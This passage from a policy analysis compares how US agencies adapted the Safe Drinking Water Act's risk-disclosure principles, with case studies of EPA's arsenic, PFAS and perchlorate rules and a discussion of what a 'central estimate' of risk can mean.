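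The shorter text also removes more than it needs to, because an agency that cannot quantify a risk can still describe the important uncertainties, suggest studies that would reduce them, and cite research that conflicts with its findings. EPA's adaptation would require it to do these things where practicable. FDA and CDC made no such commitment for qualitative assessments.

HHS, FDA and CDC all shortened one phrase, apparently by accident. The statute allows data from "accepted methods or best available methods", but they mention only accepted methods. FDA and CDC left out "best available methods" even when they set out the Act's principles for comparison. Taken literally, their version is stricter than the law because it doesn't allow data from the best available method when no accepted method exists. Neither FDA nor CDC gave a reason for the omission.

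### Labor: separate texts for illness and accidents

The Department of Labor adapted the principles for two agencies that regulate workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The department posted a first draft on 1 May 2002 that did not address the principles, then published an appendix on them three weeks later. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (CRE), which had helped to bring about the Information Quality Act, objected in its *Comments to Department of Labor* that the proposal set no minimum quality standards for information about risk.

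That objection is weak when applied to the final text on health risks, such as cancer from a chemical used in a factory. It requires the best available peer-reviewed science without adding "when available", and it keeps the first four disclosures almost unchanged for quantitative analyses. It extends the disclosure about studies to other data, "peer-reviewed where available", and requires the agency to explain why it relied on the data it chose.

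The Department of Labor's main addition was a list of other acceptable evidence, including inspectors' workplace measurements and expert testimony. It added the list partly because the statutes for OSHA and MSHA require health standards to rest on "the best available evidence", and rulemaking procedures require both agencies to consider everything the public submits. The agencies had also found few peer-reviewed studies they could use to work out how much of a substance workers in each industry were exposed to.

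The reporting requirements, by contrast, added little to what OSHA and MSHA already did. Both agencies already published a "best estimate" of health risk, usually a maximum likelihood estimate, and typically a statistical upper limit as well. To obtain a maximum likelihood estimate, analysts fit a curve relating exposure to illness, choosing the one that makes the observed cases most probable.

For accidents, the department changed the disclosures themselves. It replaced the central estimate of risk with the agency's best estimate of the number of deaths, injuries and illnesses each year, or their rate. It replaced the upper and lower bounds with a "possible range" around that estimate, and the population with the number of workers at risk in each industry. For a hypothetical rule on forklifts, OSHA would report how many people work near forklifts in warehousing, manufacturing and other industries,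 how many of them die or are injured in forklift accidents each year, and how far off those counts might be.

This suits OSHA and MSHA, whose data come mostly from injury statistics and accident reports. It also makes the estimate largely a count of past harm, whereas an estimate of cancer risk from drinking water usually projects harm that nobody has observed directly. Counting works well for forklifts because accidents are common, but it would put the risk of a kind of disaster that has not yet happened at zero, which may be wrong. In that case the agency would have to depend on experts who understand the causes, whose testimony the text allows.

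The Department of Labor and EPA also read the same words of the Act in opposite ways. EPA thought incident reports might not qualify as data from accepted or best available methods, so it made the whole requirement conditional. The Department of Labor listed incident reports as an example of such data and left the requirement in place. The department's solution is neater because it admits the evidence the agency needs without creating an excuse that could apply to other evidence.

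### Chemical accidents and nuclear reactors

EPA has a smaller program that investigates accidental releases from chemical plants and assesses the probability and consequences of future ones. EPA did not write separate disclosures for these safety assessments. The items on populations and central estimates mention only human health and ecological risk, but EPA said it would apply the health wording to safety assessments as far as practicable. It noted that these assessments may combine many kinds of information with expert judgement, and it considered them sufficient for their purpose.

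The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, did not mention the Safe Drinking Water Act in its guidelines and referred instead to its existing manuals for regulatory analysis (NRC 2002). It promised to assess uncertainty when quantifying risk and to tell the public the results "in a manner that meets the intent of" the standards OMB had referred to.

With this promise, the NRC may have indirectly accepted the SDWA principles. It also said its information must meet OMB's guidelines as well as its own, but that does not show whether it chose to adopt the principles or adapt them. To find out whether the NRC had to give the public a central estimate, a reader would have to look in its manuals.

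The NRC (2024) directive keeps the 2002 language on uncertainty and adds a commitment drawn from OMB's 2019 memorandum. For influential information, the NRC will now explain its assumptions and describe the probabilities of its optimistic and pessimistic projections, including the best and worst cases. In one way this is more demanding than the drinking water law, which lets EPA report an upper bound without saying how likely the true risk is to exceed it. However, the commitment does not include a central estimate, so readers given two extreme cases and their probabilities may not know what the NRC thinks is most likely.

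### Which assessments each agency counted

An agency could also limit the effect of the principles through its definition of "influential", which OMB had left each agency to settle.

- **EPA** included information behind its most important decisions, actions with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, and major work that undergoes peer review, and it could add other cases individually. One of its examples was its 1995 estimate of how much methylmercury a person can safely consume. Industry disputed the figure, and an expert panel that Congress had ordered later upheld it.
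- **FDA** tied the term to agency actions that cost $100 million or more a year or do material harm to the economy, public health or certain other interests. Its examples were the 1997 standards for mammography and a 2001 rule on fruit and vegetable juice.
- **CDC and ATSDR** named particular publications, including ATSDR's profiles of toxic substances.
- **The Department of Labor** also used $100 million as a benchmark. A cost of only $20 per employer could qualify if it fell on enough employers. But the department told its agencies not to apply the label routinely or in close cases.
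- **The NRC** limited the term mainly to the technical basis for rules with a substantial impact on an industry. It said that information in a licensing decision for one company might not qualify, and in 2024 it changed "may not" to "will not".

These definitions can matter more than the wording of the disclosures. FDA applied its full text to public risk assessment documents only if the information was influential, and its definition of "influential" requires a link to an agency action. A study that ranked foods by their risk of causing *Listeria* infection might therefore be exempt from the requirements if FDA published it without planning to act on it. Graham's praise for the draft suggested a broader reach. The NRC's definition would usually exclude an accident estimate for a single reactor, however serious the possible accident.

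Agencies also wrote their own provisions for emergencies. The NRC's waiver covers emergencies at licensed facilities and imminent or credible threats to health, security or the environment. In 2024 the NRC added that staff should review the information as soon as practicable afterwards. FDA's exceptions are wider than OMB's waiver for urgent situations because they also cover legal deadlines and unspecified "unforeseen circumstances".

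### What each agency kept, softened and dropped

The table covers the main texts. "Regulation limit" means that the statute requires the five disclosures only in documents that support a regulation. An agency that drops this limit widens its duty to disclose.

| Text | Kept | Softened or reworded | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, outside drinking water | all five disclosures | everything "to the extent practicable"; peer review "when available"; endpoints for ecological risk | regulation limit |
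| FDA, quantitative | populations, central estimate, bounds, uncertainties | peer review "when available"; explains why it left studies out | regulation limit; "best available methods" |
| CDC and ATSDR, quantitative | same four as FDA | same as FDA | same as FDA, plus reconciling inconsistent data |
| FDA and CDC, qualitative | duty to be clear | peer review "when available" | all five disclosures; "best available methods" |
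| Labor, health risks | peer-reviewed science; first four disclosures | adds workplace data and testimony; wider disclosure on studies | regulation limit; disclosures for non-quantitative analyses |
| Labor, accident risks | duty to be clear; uncertainties | yearly deaths and injuries replace the central estimate; a "possible range" replaces the bounds | regulation limit; disclosures for non-quantitative analyses |
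| Labor, all other programs | everything | nothing | nothing |
| NRC | no clause expressly | general promise to assess and communicate uncertainty | explicit central estimate and list of disclosures |

### Did every agency "adapt"?

The Center for Effective Government claimed that every agency chose to adapt the principles, including agencies that did not usually assess risks. Those agencies had said they would adapt the principles where applicable.

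Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the Department of Labor wrote that it "hereby adopts" the drinking water standards for every program outside OSHA and MSHA. The Center's own article quotes from the same passage.

The exception has had little practical effect, because the department did not expect its other programs to analyze risks of this kind. It still adopted the standards for those programs, the only clear adoption among these agencies, to cover "unforeseen contingencies." It said it would consider adapting the standards if a need arose.

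The NRC is a more serious problem for the Center's claim, since it regularly quantifies risk but did not announce that it would adopt or adapt the principles. Graham had asked agencies to identify which parts they were changing and why, and the NRC did not, though its reliance on its own manuals could be called a form of adaptation. The claim holds for FDA, CDC, OSHA and MSHA, and for EPA's work outside drinking water. These agencies all rewrote the principles for the risk assessments they expected to publish.

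## How drinking water rules report populations, estimates and bounds

Other agencies could rewrite the SDWA principles, but EPA must follow Congress's wording when it sets a limit on a contaminant in drinking water. Its 2001 arsenic rule is a useful example because EPA published detailed figures for four possible limits, and an expert review then recalculated the risks from much the same data.

The old arsenic limit of 50 micrograms per liter (µg/L, the same as parts per billion) dated from 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001) cut it to 10 µg/L. EPA judged 3 µg/L to be the lowest level suppliers could feasibly reach and also considered limits of 5 and 20 µg/L.

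### Whom the arsenic estimates covered

The arsenic rule applies to about 74,000 water systems, of which EPA expected 3,433 to need new treatment. WaterWorld's *EPA releases 10 ppb final arsenic rule* reported that about 13 million people would benefit. EPA defined the population for its risk estimates by exposure, as people whose tap water contains at least 3 µg/L of arsenic.

Another provision of the Act requires EPA to consider groups that may face a greater risk than the general population, such as infants, pregnant women and the elderly. EPA gave no separate estimate of the cancer risk from arsenic for any of these groups. It relied on a 1999 National Research Council report, which found that people vary markedly in their susceptibility to arsenic but that the data could not support separate estimates.

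Some commenters on the arsenic rule wanted a stricter limit to protect children. One cited a study from Chile in which more fetuses and infants died while the water contained about 800 µg/L of arsenic. EPA replied that such a dose also poisons adults, so the study did not show that infants are especially vulnerable at low doses. It accepted that infants drink more water for their weight. The National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001), an update that EPA requested after issuing the rule, gave a better reason for not adding a separate figure for childhood cancer risk. Most people in the underlying studies had drunk water containing arsenic since birth, so the lifetime risk estimates already include the higher doses of childhood.

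### The risks at four possible limits

For each limit, EPA estimated the risk of bladder and lung cancer that would remain after suppliers met it and the number of cases it would prevent.

| Limit (µg/L) | Average remaining risk, per 10,000 people | Remaining risk at the 90th percentile, per 10,000 | Cancer cases avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11–1.25 | 0.22–2.42 | 57.2–138.3 |
| 5 | 0.27–2.02 | 0.55–3.9 | 51.1–100.2 |
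| 10 | 0.63–2.99 | 1.32–6.09 | 37.4–55.7 |
| 20 | 1.1–3.85 | 2.47–8.37 | 19.0–19.8 |

At the limit EPA chose, the average exposed person would still have a 0.63 to 2.99 in 10,000 chance of getting one of these cancers from arsenic. The rule would prevent about 37 to 56 cases a year, including 21 to 30 deaths.

The table separates variability from uncertainty. The first two columns of risks show how risk varies between people. Someone at the 90th percentile faces about twice the average risk, for instance because they drink more water for their weight. Each range shows uncertainty, because its two ends give the risk to the same people under different assumptions.

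### What produced the range

EPA estimated the risks with a simulation that repeatedly drew a water intake adjusted for body weight, an arsenic concentration and a cancer risk per unit of arsenic, each from its own distribution, and combined them. The lower figures count only tap water from community systems, of which Americans drink about 1 liter a day on average. The upper figures count all water, including bottled, of which they drink about 1.2 liters.

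The cancer risk estimates came from a study in southwestern Taiwan that compared deaths in 42 villages with the arsenic in the villages' wells. EPA chose this study because it covered about 40,000 people with lifelong exposure and drew on a cancer registry. Animal studies did not help with the estimates because laboratory animals do not react to arsenic as people do.

The villagers also took in arsenic from their food and from the water in which they cooked rice and sweet potatoes. If this extra arsenic caused some of the cancers, each microgram is less dangerous than a comparison of arsenic in well water with cancer deaths suggests. EPA therefore added a liter of cooking water a day to the villagers' intake when calculating its lower risk estimates. It also assumed that their food contained about 50 µg of arsenic a day, compared with 10 µg in the American diet.

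This adjustment accounts for most of the range. Without it, the average risk at a limit of 10 µg/L is 2.41 to 2.99 in 10,000, depending on how much water people drink. With it, the risk is 0.63 to 0.76 in 10,000, although these figures also use only the estimates for men. (EPA mistakenly headed the adjusted table "without adjustment.") EPA's final range runs from the lowest adjusted figure to the highest unadjusted one.

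The range for cases avoided is much narrower, probably because it depends on the difference between two risks. Tightening the limit from 20 to 10 µg/L reduces the average risk by 0.47 in 10,000 using the lower estimates and by 0.86 in 10,000 using the upper ones. The larger reduction is less than twice the smaller, whereas the upper estimate of the risk at 10 µg/L is almost five times the lower estimate.

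### What EPA left out of the range

EPA listed other uncertainties, including the choice of statistical model, but did not widen the range to reflect them. In 2000, Morales and colleagues had published ten models of the Taiwanese deaths, some of which compared the villagers with the rest of Taiwan or with a nearby region. EPA rejected these because the villagers were poorer than the comparison groups and because most of the curves showed an implausibly steep rise in risk at low doses. It used a model that compared villagers only with one another. Of two similar models that also fitted the data well, one gave almost the same result and the other gave a combined risk 14% lower.

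EPA also had to estimate risks at doses far below those in the villages. It drew a straight line down to zero, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. Several expert panels thought the true risk might fall faster. EPA agreed that this was possible, but it had no sound basis for choosing another curve because nobody knew how arsenic causes cancer.

Two more uncertainties concerned the villagers' exposure and diet. The researchers had assigned everyone in a village the median arsenic level of its wells, although some people drank from wells with much higher levels. The villagers were also poorly nourished, and a lack of selenium in particular may make cancer more likely.

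From these points, EPA concluded that its estimate was "most likely an upper bound". But it noted that the risk could be higher, because the Taiwanese data recorded deaths and so missed anyone who developed cancer but died of something else. To allow for this, EPA raised its upper figure for cases avoided, assuming that 80% of the villagers with bladder cancer had died of it.

### A study that pointed the other way

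Under the fifth disclosure, the main study EPA had to reconcile with its estimate covered 4,058 Mormons in Millard County, Utah, in communities with median arsenic levels of 14 to 166 µg/L. They had less bladder and lung cancer than the state as a whole. Many commenters considered this the best evidence on Americans and concluded that the Taiwanese data overstated the risk.

EPA objected that the comparison was unfair, because Mormons rarely smoke and the county is mostly rural. It reanalyzed the data, comparing residents who had drunk more arsenic with those who had drunk less, and still found no detectable increase in either cancer. But the study was so small that the results were also statistically compatible with the increase that the Taiwanese model predicted.

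EPA tested the Utah study's data again rather than dismissing the study because of the smoking difference alone. It showed readers that the study neither supported nor refuted EPA's estimate, which is the kind of information the disclosure is meant to provide.

### Why EPA gave no central estimate

EPA reported a range, writing that it was not "appropriate to select a central or 'best estimate' of the risk" because of the uncertainties in the health studies and the various plausible assumptions it could make about them.

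The Act accepts an "expected risk" in place of a central estimate, but a reader cannot calculate one from averages in the table such as 0.63 and 2.99. Each average is taken across people under one set of assumptions, and EPA did not say how likely each set was to be correct.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for omitting a central estimate, since an estimate is needed only when the risk isn't known. EPA had a better reason available, because it had no agreed probabilities for its competing assumptions. In the same rule, however, EPA refers to a "central estimate" of the costs and says the true costs could be as much as 22% higher.

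The omission mattered because the choice of risk figures determined whether the rule's measurable benefits exceeded its measurable costs. On the lower figures, the costs exceeded the benefits by $40.8 million a year. On the upper figures, the benefits exceeded the costs by $17.3 million a year. EPA decided that the benefits justified the costs, partly because it expected the rule to prevent other illnesses that it could not quantify, such as skin cancer and heart disease.

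EPA also said that the remaining risk at 10 µg/L fell within or below its usual target range of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The lower average risk does, but the upper average is three times the top of that range.

EPA's air pollution office later said, in a reply printed in the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions*, that an agency should tell readers how much weight to give each part of the distribution, in addition to reporting the upper and lower bounds.

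### How the 2001 review moved the estimate

In March 2001 EPA delayed the arsenic rule and asked the National Research Council to review the science again. The Council agreed that the Taiwanese data were suitable, but it calculated the risk differently.

The Council compared the villagers with an outside population, which EPA had refused to do. A newer study had found that the estimates hardly changed whether researchers compared the villagers with neighboring counties or with all of Taiwan, which suggested that lifestyle differences were not distorting the results. The Council also doubted that poor nutrition explained the cancers, because risks had risen similarly in Chile and Argentina, where diets were better. It found the basis for EPA's assumptions about food and cooking water unclear.

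The Council then applied the results to American cancer rates, assuming that arsenic multiplies people's existing risk. Suppose a dose raises everyone's risk by 5%. It would cause 1 extra case per 1,000 people in a country where 2% would get the cancer anyway, and 3 per 1,000 in a country where 6% would. Bladder and lung cancer are more common in the United States than in Taiwan, so using American rates produced a higher estimate.

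The table compares EPA's averages with the Council's results based on American and Taiwanese rates. The results based on American rates come from EHS Today's *Study Shows Bigger Risk From Arsenic in Drinking Water*, and those based on Taiwanese rates come from WaterWorld's *National Academies study confirms cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water*. All figures are extra cancers per 10,000 people.

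| Arsenic (µg/L) | EPA, January 2001 | Council, Taiwanese rates | Council, American rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11–1.25 | 4 | about 10 |
| 5 | 0.27–2.02 | 6.5 | about 15 |
| 10 | 0.63–2.99 | more than 10 | more than 30 |
| 20 | 1.1–3.85 | more than 20 | nearly 70 |

At 10 µg/L, the Council's figure based on American rates is more than ten times EPA's upper figure. The comparison is inexact because the Council estimated the risk to someone who drinks water at that concentration every day, while EPA averaged over people with different intakes and concentrations. This explains part of the gap but probably not most of it, since even EPA's upper figure for the 90th percentile is only 6.09.

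EPA had quantified an adjustment that lowered the risk, and the other reasons it discussed were mostly ones that might lower it further. Its range excluded the choices that raised the estimate, which were an outside comparison group and American cancer rates, so a reader who took 2.99 as an upper bound would have been badly misled.

EPA nevertheless kept the limit at 10 µg/L, and suppliers had until 23 January 2006 to comply, as EPA (2003) recorded.

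Later research could not settle which estimate was more accurate. *Utility of Recent Studies to Assess the National Research Council 2001 Estimates* (Gibb, Haver and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 14 studies of low exposures and found that they had too few people, or too short an exposure, to detect risks of the size the Council had estimated. At 10 µg/L, the added lung cancer risk would be 30 to 50 times smaller than the risk Americans already face. For example, a study of 56,378 Danes found no link between arsenic and either cancer, but half of them had average exposures of 0.7 µg/L or less.

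### PFAS: single figures and missing effects

PFAS are a class of thousands of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly and are used in products such as firefighting foam and stain-resistant carpets. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) set limits of 4 nanograms per liter (ng/L) for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, and 10 ng/L for three others, PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA.

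It also limited mixtures of those last three and a sixth chemical, PFBS, because their effects may add up. A supplier divides each chemical's concentration by a level that EPA considers safe, then adds the results. The total may not exceed 1. Water with 8 ng/L each of PFHxS and PFNA would score 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and exceed the limit, although neither chemical would do so alone.

The rule's summary gives single figures where the arsenic rule gave ranges. EPA expected the limits to prevent 9,614 deaths and 29,858 illnesses over the following decades. It put the measurable benefits at $1,549.40 million a year and the measurable costs at $1,548.64 million. EPA analyzes the uncertainties later in the 226-page document.

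Such exact figures suggest more certainty than EPA had. The benefits exceed the costs by only $760,000 a year, or about one part in 2,000. Between the proposal and the final rule, EPA raised its benefit estimate from about $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The cost estimate also left out treatment for PFNA, HFPO-DA and PFBS, because EPA lacked nationally representative data on how often they occur. EPA thought including this treatment would add about 5% to the costs, roughly a hundred times the gap between benefits and costs.

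Many health effects have no figure either. EPA said that PFOA and PFOS harm the immune and hormone systems but that it could not yet quantify the harm. It estimated PFNA's effects on development only in a side analysis, and it gave no figures for many possible effects of the other chemicals. Because the measurable costs and benefits were so close, EPA's conclusion that the rule was worthwhile depended largely on these omitted effects. The summary names them, so readers can see what the total excludes.

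In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, propose to extend the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031, and rescind the other limits. That September it asked a federal appeals court to strike down those other limits, which were still in the regulations at the start of 2026.

### Perchlorate: how the choice of population changes the answer

Perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel and fireworks, interferes with the thyroid gland, which needs iodine to make hormones. EPA (2026) explained that if a pregnant woman's thyroid hormone levels change, her child's brain may develop abnormally.

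In 2008 EPA treated pregnant women and their fetuses as the most sensitive population and made a preliminary decision not to regulate perchlorate, because very few water systems had enough of it to cause harm. The next year, it also considered infants and children, which gave a much lower estimate of the harmful concentration. In 2011 EPA decided to regulate perchlorate based on the lower estimate.

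Suppose a person can safely consume 1 µg of a hypothetical chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. A 70 kg adult who drinks 2 liters of water a day would reach that dose at a concentration of 35 µg/L. A 5 kg baby who drinks 0.75 liters a day, mixed with formula, would reach it at just under 7 µg/L. The acceptable concentration for the baby is about one-fifth of the adult's, even though the evidence about the chemical is the same.

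EPA now regards the 2011 decision as a mistake, partly because the lower levels did not come from a peer-reviewed model. It withdrew the decision in 2020, but a court ruled in 2023 that EPA had no power to do so. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026) therefore proposed a health goal of 20 µg/L and a limit of 20, 40 or 80 µg/L, but stated that the benefits would not justify the costs. EPA must sign a final rule by 21 May 2027.

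People still disagree about whom the goal protects. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that won the case, argued in *The EPA’s Proposed Tap Water Standard for Rocket Fuel Perchlorate Threatens Millions* that perchlorate harms fetuses and children well below 20 µg/L. According to EPA's summary of the public hearing (2026), one speaker argued that all the proposed limits were below levels that had shown no effect in controlled human studies, including studies of sensitive groups. A central estimate for "the population" would not resolve this dispute.

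### How wide the ranges are

Dividing each range's upper figure by its lower one makes ranges in different units comparable. The National Research Council's entries in the table are the arsenic concentrations at which 1% more people would get cancer, according to different statistical models.

| Estimate | Range | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, average risk at 3 µg/L | 0.11–1.25 per 10,000 | 11 |
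| EPA, average risk at 10 µg/L | 0.63–2.99 per 10,000 | 4.7 |
| EPA, average risk at 20 µg/L | 1.1–3.85 per 10,000 | 3.5 |
| EPA, cases avoided at 3 µg/L | 57.2–138.3 a year | 2.4 |
| EPA, cases avoided at 10 µg/L | 37.4–55.7 a year | 1.5 |
| Council, lung cancer in Taiwan | 33–94 µg/L | 2.8 |
| Council, bladder cancer in Taiwan | 102–443 µg/L | 4.3 |

Within a single analysis, the upper figure is usually between 1.5 and 5 times the lower, and at most about 11 times. The gap between analyses is larger. The Council's figure based on American rates is nearly 50 times EPA's lower figure at 10 µg/L and about 90 times at 3 µg/L, though the two were not measuring quite the same thing.

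These ratios understate the uncertainty because EPA's upper and lower figures come from two sets of assumptions and are not percentiles, so the true risk could lie outside them. If arsenic were harmless below some threshold, the lower figure could be zero, making the ratio meaningless. The Council thought any such threshold was probably too low to matter for American drinking water.

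## What "central estimate" can mean

In 2001, EPA declined to choose a central estimate of the cancer risk from arsenic. It could have chosen among several statistics, because Paragraph B defines neither "expected risk" nor "central estimate." The choice hardly matters when the evidence is good, because the usual candidates lie close together, but they can differ by a factor of 50 or more when the evidence is poor.

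### Five candidates

The invented town with a solvent in its water shows how the candidates differ. Its scientists thought there was a 20% chance that the true risk was 0 extra cancers per 1,000 people, a 40% chance that it was 1, a 20% chance that it was 2, a 16% chance that it was 10 and a 4% chance that it was 50.

| Statistic | Value for the town | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 | Which single value is most likely? |
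| Median | 1 | Which value has about as much probability above it as below? |
| Mean | 4.4 | How many cases would there be on average across many such towns? |
| Geometric mean | 0 | What is the typical order of magnitude? |
| Best-fit model result | depends on the study | Which version of a chosen model matches the data best? |

Analysts calculate a geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the values and converting the result back. It suits quantities that differ by factors, such as 1, 10 and 100, which have a geometric mean of 10 and an ordinary mean of 37. But if zero has any probability, the geometric mean is zero, which makes it useless for a chemical that may be harmless. If the town's scientists ruled out zero and kept the other odds in proportion, the geometric mean would be 2.3.

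The best-fit result is the maximum likelihood estimate that OSHA reports for workplace chemicals. It comes from fitting a curve to observed cases rather than from a distribution like the town's, and it does not measure the probability that analysts chose the right type of curve.

In ordinary English, "central" fits the median best. The mean, or expected risk, for the town is far from the middle, because the scientists think there is an 80% chance that the true risk is lower.

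### Why cost-benefit analysis needs the mean

Suppose a treatment plant costing $3 million would remove all the solvent, and officials value each cancer avoided at $1 million. The plant is worth $4.4 million using the mean and $1 million using the median, so officials should build it if they use the mean but not if they use the median.

To see which answer is better, suppose there are 100 such towns, each with a different solvent about which scientists are equally unsure. Officials who go by the median would treat none of them. If the probabilities are right, this will be the right decision in about 80 towns, where treatment would have cost more than it was worth. The other 20 towns will have about 360 cancers between them. Treating all 100 towns would cost $300 million and prevent about 440 cancers, a benefit valued at $440 million.

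The mean gives the right total because it weights each possible outcome by its probability. Analysts can multiply it by a number of people or a value per case, and they can add the means for different towns or chemicals, but medians do not add up this way. The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006), a draft OMB later dropped, accordingly gave central or expected estimates "an especially critical role" in cost-benefit analysis.

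This argument assumes that the tenth cancer counts as much as the first. Someone who especially fears large disasters would want to know more than the mean. The argument also assumes that analysts have probabilities, which EPA did not have for arsenic. EPA's lower risk figures implied a net measurable loss of $40.8 million a year, and its upper figures implied a net gain of $17.3 million. If those were the only two possibilities, the upper figures would need a probability of at least 70% for the rule to break even on average.

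### How far the mean can exceed the median

Risk estimates often come from multiplying uncertain quantities. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives the simple equation risk = concentration × intake × potency. Multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve.

If uncertainty about a risk follows a lognormal distribution, the true risk is as likely to be at least ten times the median as it is to be at most a tenth of it. The mean is higher than the median because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. If the median is 1, for example, a value ten times as high is 9 above it, while a value a tenth as high is only 0.9 below it.

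The size of the effect depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. Three formulas are enough:

- 95th percentile = median × exp(1.645σ)
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)
- mode = median × exp(−σ²)

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile.

Suppose the 95th percentile is 10 times the median.

1. Then exp(1.645σ) = 10, so σ = ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 2.303 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40.
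2. Half of σ² is 1.96 ÷ 2 = 0.98.
3. The mean is exp(0.98) times the median, or about 2.7 times.

On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2 above the median, or σ/2 standard deviations. Here σ/2 is 0.70, which corresponds to the 76th percentile of a normal distribution.

If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, σ doubles to 2.80. The mean is then exp(σ²/2) = exp(3.92), or about 50, times the median. It lies 1.40 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, near the 92nd percentile. The mode falls to about 1/2,500 of the median. An agency could therefore call the mean, the median or the mode "central", even though the mean is more than 100,000 times the mode.

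| 95th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies | Share of the mean from the top 5% of possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63rd | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |
| 1,000 | about 6,800 | 98th | 99% |

Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, points out that the 95th percentile is normally well above the mean, but that the mean can exceed it when the distribution is extremely skewed. In a lognormal distribution, this happens when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. An agency that reported a range from the median to the 95th percentile in such a case would leave out the expected risk, which is the mean.

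The last column of the table shows the weakness of the mean. When the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the top 5% of the analysts' distribution. The analysts usually know least about these values, and a small change in how they draw that end of the distribution can change the mean a lot while hardly affecting the median.

The formula also fails for large risks, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the median risk is 1 in 1,000 and the 95th percentile is 1 in 10, the formula gives a mean of 5%, but more than half of that comes from values above 1. Capping those values at 1 cuts the mean to about 2.5%, or 25 times the median. The correction is negligible for risks of around 1 in a million, which are common in drinking water.

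### Why EPA distrusted central estimates in 1986

For cancer, EPA long avoided choosing among these statistics by reporting only an upper limit, for reasons related to how scientists test chemicals.

A standard test uses at least 50 animals of each sex at each of three doses, plus an untreated group, and usually lasts 18 to 24 months. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 would almost never show up in so few animals, so laboratories give doses close to the most the animals can tolerate. An EPA staff paper (2004) cites a finding that tests with lower top doses would have missed more than two-thirds of the cancer effects detected in one large series of feeding studies. EPA must then estimate the risk at the much lower doses people receive.

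Suppose a chemical causes tumors in 10 of 50 rats at the top dose. If risk is proportional to dose, about 5 of 50 rats should get tumors at half that dose. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, 2 or 3 should. Finding tumors in 4 rats would fit either assumption reasonably well. But at a thousandth of the top dose, the first assumption gives a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the second gives 2 in 10 million. It is also possible that so small a dose has no effect.

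In its cancer guidelines, EPA (1986) said that fit to the experimental data was not an effective way to choose among models. The models nearly agree at the high doses used in experiments but diverge at the low doses people face. The National Research Council (1994) estimated that fitting different models to the same data could change the risk estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more.

A best estimate can also be unstable within a single model. EPA's default was the multistage model, in which cancer develops through a series of steps. A simple version, for animals that never get the tumor without exposure, is:

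risk = 1 − exp(−(q₁d + q₂d²))

Here *d* is the dose, and analysts choose q₁ and q₂ to fit the data, with neither allowed to be negative. At very low doses *d*² is tiny, so the risk depends almost entirely on q₁. Suppose again that 10 of 50 rats get tumors at the top dose and no untreated rats do. The table gives the risk to a rat at a thousandth of the top dose, for two possible results at half the top dose.

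| Rats with tumors at half the top dose | Best-fit risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 0.2 per million | about 220 per million |
| 3 of 50 | 25 per million | about 270 per million |

With two affected rats, the best-fitting value of q₁ is zero. With three, it is slightly above zero, and the best estimate of the low-dose risk rises more than a hundredfold, while the upper limit rises by about a fifth. A regulator who wanted a figure that would not change much with the next experiment had good reason to prefer the upper limit.

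In its guidelines, EPA called that figure a "plausible upper limit" that does not necessarily give a realistic prediction, and said the true risk "may be as low as zero". It told staff to state the range from zero to the upper limit and to round the final figure to one significant digit.

Suppose the upper limit is a lifetime risk of 2 in 10,000 and a million people are exposed. EPA could say that the chemical will probably cause no more than 200 cancers and may cause none. It could not say that it expects 200. It also could not say that it expects 100, the midpoint, because the method does not show that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. EPA's 2004 staff paper repeated that the agency's risk estimates were upper bounds.

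The cancer risk from low doses of some chemicals could plausibly be zero. A substance may cause tumors in rats through a process that people do not have, or only at doses high enough to damage tissue. EPA eventually concluded that chloroform worked in the second way, and set the drinking water limit for chloroform on the assumption that risk was not proportional to dose.

When there is a substantial chance that a chemical is harmless, the choice of statistic can also determine whether the central estimate is zero. Suppose scientists assign a 60% probability to a chemical being harmless and a 40% probability to it posing a risk of 2 in 10,000. The mode and median are both zero, while the mean is 0.8 in 10,000, or 80 cancers among a million people.

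EPA's 1986 guidelines left open the possibility of central estimates. They said that no established procedure yet existed for making "most likely" or "best" estimates within the range, but promised to provide them if data and procedures became available. EPA thought this would be easiest with human data and with exposures similar to those already studied. Arsenic in drinking water had human data, and the exposures being assessed were closer to those already studied than for most chemicals.

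Twenty years later, the National Research Council committee reviewing OMB's draft bulletin asked EPA whether it still believed that central estimates of low-dose risk were "meaningless" (*Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*, 2007). "Meaningless" was the committee's summary, and it is harsher than EPA's 1986 discussion of low-dose models. EPA replied that in 1986 it had used one model both to fit the data and to extend the curve to low doses. Its 2005 guidelines separated these steps, so it could give a central estimate where it had data without claiming to know the best estimate at much lower doses. The new guidelines also recognized the usefulness of central estimates "when practicable".

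### The case for giving a central estimate

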